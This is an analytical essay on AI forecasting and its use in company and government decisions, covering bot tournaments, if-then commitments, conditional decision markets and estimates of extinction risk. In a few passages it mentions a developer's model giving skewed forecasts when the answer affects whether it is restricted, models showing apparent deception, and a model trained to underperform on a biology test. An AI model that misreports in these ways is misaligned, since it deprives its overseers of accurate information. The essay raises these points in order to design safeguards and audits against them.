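Artificial intelligence is one of 17 subjects in the Metaculus bot tournaments. If the 99 questions that the Pros and bots both answered in the spring were spread evenly across subjects, about six were about AI. A bot could therefore predict oil prices and elections very well and still be poor at forecasting AI, the subject a developer cares about most.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* argues that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, before the end of the year. If Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis holds up, AI has solved one. A single miss like this means little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but repeated errors in the same direction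 are more worrying. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, which works badly when progress keeps speeding up.

Telling the bot to assume rapid progress doesn't seem to fix this. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that a bot given this instruction just raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what rapid progress would imply.

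Bots have also had trouble with conditional forecasts, which a developer needs if it wants to know how a six-month delay would affect its competitors. When the Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The Institute is now running tests in Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on to see the effect, which they can't do with a real product launch.

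A bot will answer a question even when it has no relevant record of accuracy. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, the writer Richard Hanania and a Metaculus director asked the site's new forecasting tool whether AI would kill 80% of humanity by 2100. The tool's results on four-month questions are a poor guide to how reliable that answer is.

### Many copies of the same opinion

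Averaging works best when forecasters make different mistakes. If each forecast has a typical error of s and the correlation between any two errors is r, the typical error of the average of n forecasts is:

error = s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If forecasts have a typical error of 20 percentage points and their errors are uncorrelated, averaging ten of them reduces the error to 6 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten reduces it only to 18 points, and averaging a hundred barely improves on that. Bots that use the same model and read the same news probably have highly correlated errors, so ten runs may agree closely because they share a model and sources, not because the evidence is strong. One remedy is to mix models. Metaculus reports that the best open-source bot in its spring 2026 tournament, which came 11th, combined several leading models, including xAI's Grok, whose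 forecasts were less correlated with the rest.

Adding weaker bots to a team can lower its score. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the Pros, compared with −0.3 for a team of the ten best.

Training could also unintentionally make a developer's model too optimistic about the company and its products. Good scores on election forecasts wouldn't reveal this bias, because it could be limited to questions about the company. Google's employees, for example, were too optimistic mainly about their own projects. A model that misbehaves in other ways might also give misleading forecasts when the answer affects whether the developer restricts it.

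The developer could check for this by scoring its model's forecasts about the developer separately and giving the same questions to competitors' models and a few outside forecasters. If its own model gives a 90% chance that a new safeguard will withstand attack and three competitors' models give about 60%, staff should find out why before they rely on the safeguard. Agreement among the models would be only limited reassurance, because they may have learned from much of the same text.

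## Should forecasts guide the decisions of AI companies and governments?

Forecasts can help a company or a government decide when to start preparing for a dangerous AI ability, what to do if it appears, and whose judgment to trust. The economist Robin Hanson would let betting markets choose between policies. However, a conditional forecast can be correct and still make a useful safety measure look harmful. Critics doubt that anyone can forecast AI's worst dangers well enough to justify costly laws.

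### Preparing before the danger is certain

Safeguards and laws take a long time to prepare. The European Commission had to wait 13 months after publishing its code of practice for general-purpose AI before it could enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. If models' time horizon doubles every four months, it grows more than ninefold in that time. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* warns that another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, might let a developer reach AGI even faster, within a few months of training, so the rules have to exist beforehand.

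This argument assumes that preparing too early does less harm than preparing too late. It also seems to require a reasonably accurate date, which forecasters have rarely given. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted a date about five years too late for the virology test, while company leaders have mostly predicted dates that were too early. Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, compared the debate about extinction to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". In his view, people who prepare too early may prepare for the wrong technology.

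The decision to prepare often doesn't depend on a precise date. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build and costs $20 million, and would prevent $500 million of damage if a dangerous ability appeared within that year. The developer should start now if the chance of that is above 4%, because 4% of $500 million is $20 million. A forecaster who says 10% and one who says 60% disagree a great deal, but both should tell the developer to start. If preparing meant a pause that cost $300 million, the threshold would be 60%, and the developer would need a much better forecast.

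Lead time is therefore a strong argument for modest preparations but a weaker one for burdensome restrictions. Some preparations also help against many dangers. Strong security for a model's files, for example, is useful whether a thief wants the model for hacking or for biology, so it can be worthwhile even if forecasters focus on the wrong danger.

### Agreeing on what to do instead of when

People who disagree about when an AI ability will appear can still agree on what should happen if it does. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if those safeguards aren't ready. The capability thresholds in developers' safety policies work in much the same way.

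Karnofsky's main example is a model that can coach someone through making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model reaches the threshold if its advice gives that person a substantial chance of success, such as more than 10%. After that, its developer may offer the model only where determined users reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both shouldn't keep the model at all.

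Someone who expects such a model next year should welcome this commitment because it would bring safeguards soon. If the model never exists, as skeptics expect, the commitment would require little more than running the tests. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the researchers who recommended if-then commitments in the journal *Science*.

A reader of *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, which supports if-then commitments, asked whether this means that developers should "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". Developers would need to stop well before the brink, and how far before depends on how quickly models improve between tests. An if-then commitment therefore makes the date less important, but developers still need to forecast. They also need to forecast so that they can hire people in time. Anthropic has said that several of its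 safety teams had to speed up hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for models at AI Safety Level 3.

It is also unclear whether developers will keep these promises. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines one written in 2020 that would have paused AI development if a model showed what looked like deception. It argues that models have now done this, so companies should pause as though they had made the commitment. No company actually made it, so none broke it, but the example shows that a warning sign can seem less alarming when it arrives than it did in advance. That is a good reason to write the conditions down precisely and name who will judge whether they have been met.

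Companies can also change written promises. Anthropic, for example, made its promise to pause depend on its competitors. Karnofsky had suggested a similar escape clause for early, voluntary commitments. He didn't expect such commitments to stop companies from racing toward large profits. He thought governments might be ready to write the proven ones into law about two years later, but after that time California's law still lets developers choose their own thresholds.

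### Keeping score

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at Metaculus argues that probabilities make people accountable because others can track who consistently predicts AI progress well. Google's first internal market, for example, showed that employees were too optimistic about their own projects.

Checking whether a company's forecasts are well calibrated requires a fairly large number of forecasts that resolve soon. Suppose a company gives each of ten unrelated safety projects an 80% chance of finishing on time, and six do. A well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly about 12% of the time, so the company may just have been unlucky. If it makes 20 such forecasts and only 12 come true, bad luck is a much less likely explanation, because a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about 3% of the time.

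A company that knows outsiders will score its forecasts can protect its record by making only easy predictions or none. Someone outside the company should therefore choose the questions and publish the ones it declines to answer. Critics who expect disaster, or who expect progress to stall, should answer the same questions.

### Choosing policies by betting

Hanson first proposed decision markets in April 1996, and in *My Best Idea* (2026) he still considers them his best idea. He calls their use in government "futarchy". In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013), he proposes that voters choose goals, expressed as an official measure of national welfare, and that traders bet on which policies would raise it.

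A company could try this on a smaller scale. To decide whether to delay a model's release, it could open two markets on whether the model will cause a serious accident. Bets in one would count only if the company delays the release, and bets in the other only if it releases the model promptly. Traders whose bets don't count would get their money back. If a bet on an accident costs less in the delay market, it seems the company should delay.

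In 2007, according to Asterisk, the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Daniel Kahneman, along with other scholars, said that prediction markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making". But following the prices in a pair of conditional markets can lead to the wrong decision even when those prices are exactly right.

Suppose 30% of a company's models are dangerous. The company's staff can often tell which ones, so they delay 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. A delay halves the chance of an accident, from 20% to 10% for a dangerous model and from 2% to 1% for a safe one. Traders know all these figures but can't tell which models are dangerous. For every 1,000 models, the results are:

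| Decision | Dangerous models | Safe models | Accidents | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 240 | 70 | 24.7 | 8.0% |
| Prompt release | 60 | 630 | 24.6 | 3.6% |

Traders should therefore price an accident at 8.0% if the company delays and 3.6% if it doesn't. Delay looks harmful because the company mostly delays dangerous models, just as hospital patients are more likely to die than other people. If the company believed the prices and stopped delaying models, accidents would rise from about 49 per 1,000 models to 74. If it delayed every model, they would fall to 37.

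Statisticians distinguish between P(accident | delay), the chance of an accident among models the company delays, and P(accident | do(delay)), the chance if someone imposed a delay regardless of the model. In this example, the first is 8.0% and the second is 3.7%. A decision-maker needs the second, but a conditional market estimates the first. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this objection in 2015, and the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight has since developed it at length in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*.

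### Can better design fix the prices?

Hanson has long acknowledged this problem, which he calls decision selection bias. *Decision Selection Bias* explains that it arises only when the decision depends on information that the prices don't include. One remedy is to give traders that information or let insiders trade. If traders saw test results showing that a model was dangerous, they would put the chance of an accident at 10% with a delay and 20% without a delay, and the prices would correctly point to a delay. But the company would have to reveal confidential results or allow the kind of betting for which OpenAI dismissed an employee. An internal market would make either option easier.

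Another remedy is to make some decisions at random. Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. In the example, the company would promptly release 15 or 16 of the 310 models it had meant to delay. About 16% of these would cause accidents, compared with 8% of those it delayed, so traders could see that delay halves the risk.

They would see this only if they could bet separately on the models released at random. If the company mixed those models with its other prompt releases, the accident rate for prompt releases would rise only from 3.6% to 3.8%, and delay would still look harmful. About 12 of the 15 or 16 randomly released models would be dangerous, and few companies could defend releasing them to get a better forecast.

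A safer version would randomly delay 5% of the models the company had meant to release. About 1.8% of the delayed models would cause accidents, half the rate for the others, so comparing the two groups would also show the benefit of delay. The company would lose sales rather than put safety at risk. But a company that releases ten models a year would delay one at random only about once every three years. Traders would expect a refund nearly every time, so they would have little reason to research the question.

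Hanson also suggests letting the market make the decision, so that a manager's private knowledge can't affect it. Dynomight replies with an example of a bet on two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organizer will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund bets on the other. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but traders have reason to pay more for B. If someone discovers that B always lands tails, its price will fall and traders who bet on it will get their money back, and if it always lands heads, they'll win.

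A Manifold user tried this with play money and promised to reveal coin B's type a day before the market closed. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that B's price rose to 90%. In another test on the site, a decision market used to choose moves in rock-paper-scissors beat a human opponent 4–3, but random play would win such a match half the time.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that B's early price was badly biased. He says this happened because traders set the price before the organizer revealed new information and made the decision. A company could avoid this bias by using only prices from just before it decides. If it doesn't know when it will decide, it can open a new market at each possible moment and include "wait" as an option. This answers the coin example well, but a developer may struggle to guarantee that nobody will learn anything important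 between the last trade and the decision.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that markets can also create the bias themselves. Suppose traders believe that a market would approve a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square only if the economy were strong. Bets that count only if the city builds the bull then become more valuable, which could get a wasteful statue approved. A market might also reject an emergency AI safety program if traders took its approval as a sign that disaster was near. These failures are hypothetical, and traders might equally see the bull as a sign of desperation.

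The essay's real-world evidence is Ford's market in new car features, where many prices were too high. The essay suggests that employees took Ford's decision to test a feature as a sign of merit. But prices that correctly accounted for that decision would still have matched the results for the features Ford tested, so employees must have overestimated what a test implied or made some other mistake. Ford may also have canceled some of the bets that the researchers counted as losses.

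### Traders who want to influence the decision

An expert may also profit from misleading a company that always picks the option with the best forecast. Suppose a market gives plan A a 50% chance of success and plan B 60%, but an expert knows the true chances are 55% and 30%. The company pays her for improving the Brier score, but only on the plan it carries out. If she corrects both forecasts, the company picks A and she expects to earn 0.0025. If she leaves A alone and lowers B only to 51%, the company picks B and she expects to earn 0.046, about 18 times as much.

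*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) shows that a company can reward honest forecasts if it gives every option some chance of selection and adjusts the payments accordingly. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out, however, that the company must then sometimes choose an option it expects to be worse.

Other traders may care more about the decision than about their bets. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* considers a market that settles at random 1% of the time and otherwise refunds every bet. Officials still look at the market prices, and they choose the contractor with the higher price 80% of the time. A contractor could risk up to about 160 times the contract's value to raise its own market price and still expect to profit, because its bets would nearly always be refunded. A wealthy AI developer could do the same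 in a market on whether to regulate it.

Suspicion that a prediction market is being manipulated can lead people to make worse decisions. In a laboratory experiment, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan found that people playing managers trusted market prices less when they suspected manipulation, and chose worse policies even when nobody was manipulating the market.

Conditional markets can still provide useful evidence. Dynomight would like to see more of them, as long as people treat the prices as skeptically as they would a correlation in medical data. They suit frequent, reversible choices that a company can easily randomize, such as which customers get a new safeguard first. They are a poor guide to whether a company should release an unusually dangerous model.

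### Are the estimates too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base laws on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They say a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, and they think none of these estimates has an adequate basis.

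A forecaster can usually justify a probability with records of similar events, as car insurers do, or with a reliable theory. Scientists who estimate asteroid risk use both. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics helps them extrapolate to rare large ones. Extinction from AI has no comparable record or theory. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that counting deaths from AI so far wouldn't help, because they are too few to establish a trend and involve today's technology.

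That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at almost zero. The median was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

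Forecasters' track records can't settle the disagreement either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance, this forecaster overstates it 10,000-fold, yet the expected penalty on the Brier score is only about 0.0001. It would take around a trillion forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better.

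This is a convincing case against treating any one of these numbers as a measurement. But a government that leaves AI unrestricted also relies on a judgment about the risk, even if it never states a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers replied that policies should also work well if the risk is high.

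Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests reporting ignorance separately from the probability estimate. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You have evidence of a star on one side in six, which Lohn calls Belief, and as many as four in six could have one, which he calls Plausibility. If you only estimated the chance of a star at one in three, you would leave out this range. Likewise, an expert who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% might have strong evidence on both sides, or hardly any. Lohn recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

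The range of estimates matters more for some policies than for others. Lohn cites a study in which a skeptical group put the risk at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. A measure that removed a tenth of the risk would reduce it by 0.01 percentage points on the skeptical group's estimate and 2.5 points on the concerned group's. Cheap protection against the theft of models might be worthwhile under either estimate, but halting AI development would be much harder to justify under the lower one.

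Forecasters can also answer narrower questions than whether humanity will survive. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, because people can check their accuracy and forecasters can build a track record. For example, the laboratory trial with novices gave forecasters reason to revise their estimates of biological risk, though the chance of extinction remained uncertain.

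### Could forecasts start a race?

A forecast that a rival will soon have powerful AI can make a developer hurry, so the forecast may come true partly because people believed it. Suppose a company plans six months of safety testing, then cuts it to two after hearing that a rival is three months behind. If the rival was a year behind, the company gave up four months of testing unnecessarily.

A better forecast would have prevented that mistake, but an accurate forecast of a close race could do the same harm. Governments may react in a similar way. Anthropic sent its forecast to the White House along with requests for more power plants and tighter limits on chip sales to China. It is unclear how much such forecasts have sped up AI, since developers already had strong commercial reasons to hurry.

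Keeping forecasts secret wouldn't solve this, because companies and governments would still make their own, possibly with worse information. Forecasts can also give developers a reason to slow down. OpenAI's forecasters expected a later GPT-4 launch to reduce the danger of a race, but the company didn't wait. An if-then commitment that applied to every leading developer would remove much of the reason to rush, since rivals would have to stop at the same point. It would need enforcement, though, because otherwise only the careful companies would stop.

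### Developers who control the outcome

Dynomight mentions that the chair of Tesla's board could bet on the share price and then fire or keep Elon Musk to win the bet. Developers have similar power over forecasts about their own models. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) notes that researchers have studied when a scoring rule might tempt forecasters to do something undesirable to make their predictions more accurate.

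For example, a developer might tell a regulator that its next model has a 10% chance of crossing a threshold for biological risk. The developer's Brier score will be 0.01 if the model doesn't cross the threshold and 0.81 if it does. The developer could protect its score and avoid paying for stronger safeguards by testing the model halfheartedly.

A company's control over the outcome it forecasts can be useful, for example if it predicts that it will finish a safeguard by June and works harder to be right. But it might instead change how the result is measured. Outside testers should therefore decide whether the event happened, and independent forecasters should answer the same question. A regulator can also learn about a company's judgment by asking it for predictions about competitors, whose models it can't control.

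### Tests that become targets

A measure often becomes less informative once people have a reason to aim for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Developers already optimize their models for well-known programming tests, which makes forecasts of the scores less informative too. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a Metaculus forecast of a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agree with the number, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams, which they think reveals little about whether AI could do people's jobs.

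A safety rule based on test scores gives developers a reason to keep those scores low. If a law requires expensive safeguards once a model scores 50% on a biology test, a developer could avoid them by training the model to do badly on questions like those in the test, without making it less helpful to someone building a weapon. Even honest testers can miss an ability if they use the wrong prompts or tools.

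Regulators can make this harder by keeping some questions secret, replacing them regularly and paying skilled testers to get the best performance they can from a model. The Carnegie Endowment paper also recommends tests that are easier than the dangerous task. A model that fails an easy test even at its best performance probably can't do the harder task. But changing the questions often would break the long series of measurements that forecasters need to extrapolate a trend. A regulator could keep one secret test unchanged to track the trend and use newer ones to decide whether a model needs safeguards.

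### What should a government do with a developer's forecast?

A government could require developers to publish their forecasts, since the public may never see the estimates that developers make under the EU's code. Investors could then check the forecasts against a developer's other statements, but publication could also reveal the developer's plans to competitors or encourage them to hurry.

The government can reduce these risks by keeping the answers confidential until the company releases the model. It should write the questions itself and require probabilities. It should also ask for the evidence and method behind each forecast, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. It should not punish companies for honest forecasts that turn out wrong, or they will give the vaguest answers they can. Even without a new law, legislators can ask about thresholds and forecasts in hearings and letters.

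An audit would make these answers more trustworthy. An auditor can check whether the company made a prediction before seeing the results, whether its budget assumes the same dates, and whether its testers made a serious effort to find dangerous abilities. The auditor can't know whether a prediction about next year is correct. Karnofsky expects if-then commitments to depend in the long run on qualified outside auditors and regulation.

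The government could also commission its own forecasts at little cost. A group of superforecasters could answer 50 questions a year for about $500,000, and a bot could answer the same 50 every day for about $91,000. Either would need confidential test results from the developers to do well on questions about unreleased models. *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (Ahart, 2026) quotes similar advice to treat markets on scientific risks as "one signal among many" and not as a replacement for expertise.

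A sensible system would probably combine forecasts with tests, starting with confidential forecasts from developers and independent forecasts on the same questions. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a dangerous ability within a year at 5%, while the government's forecasters put it at 30%. If a safeguard is worth building whenever the chance is above 4%, the government can require it immediately without deciding which forecast is right. It can then ask both sides for their evidence and have an auditor examine the developer's tests. For a measure as costly as delaying a model, the government should rely mainly on test results and a rule written in advance that leaves enough margin for the model to improve before the next test.
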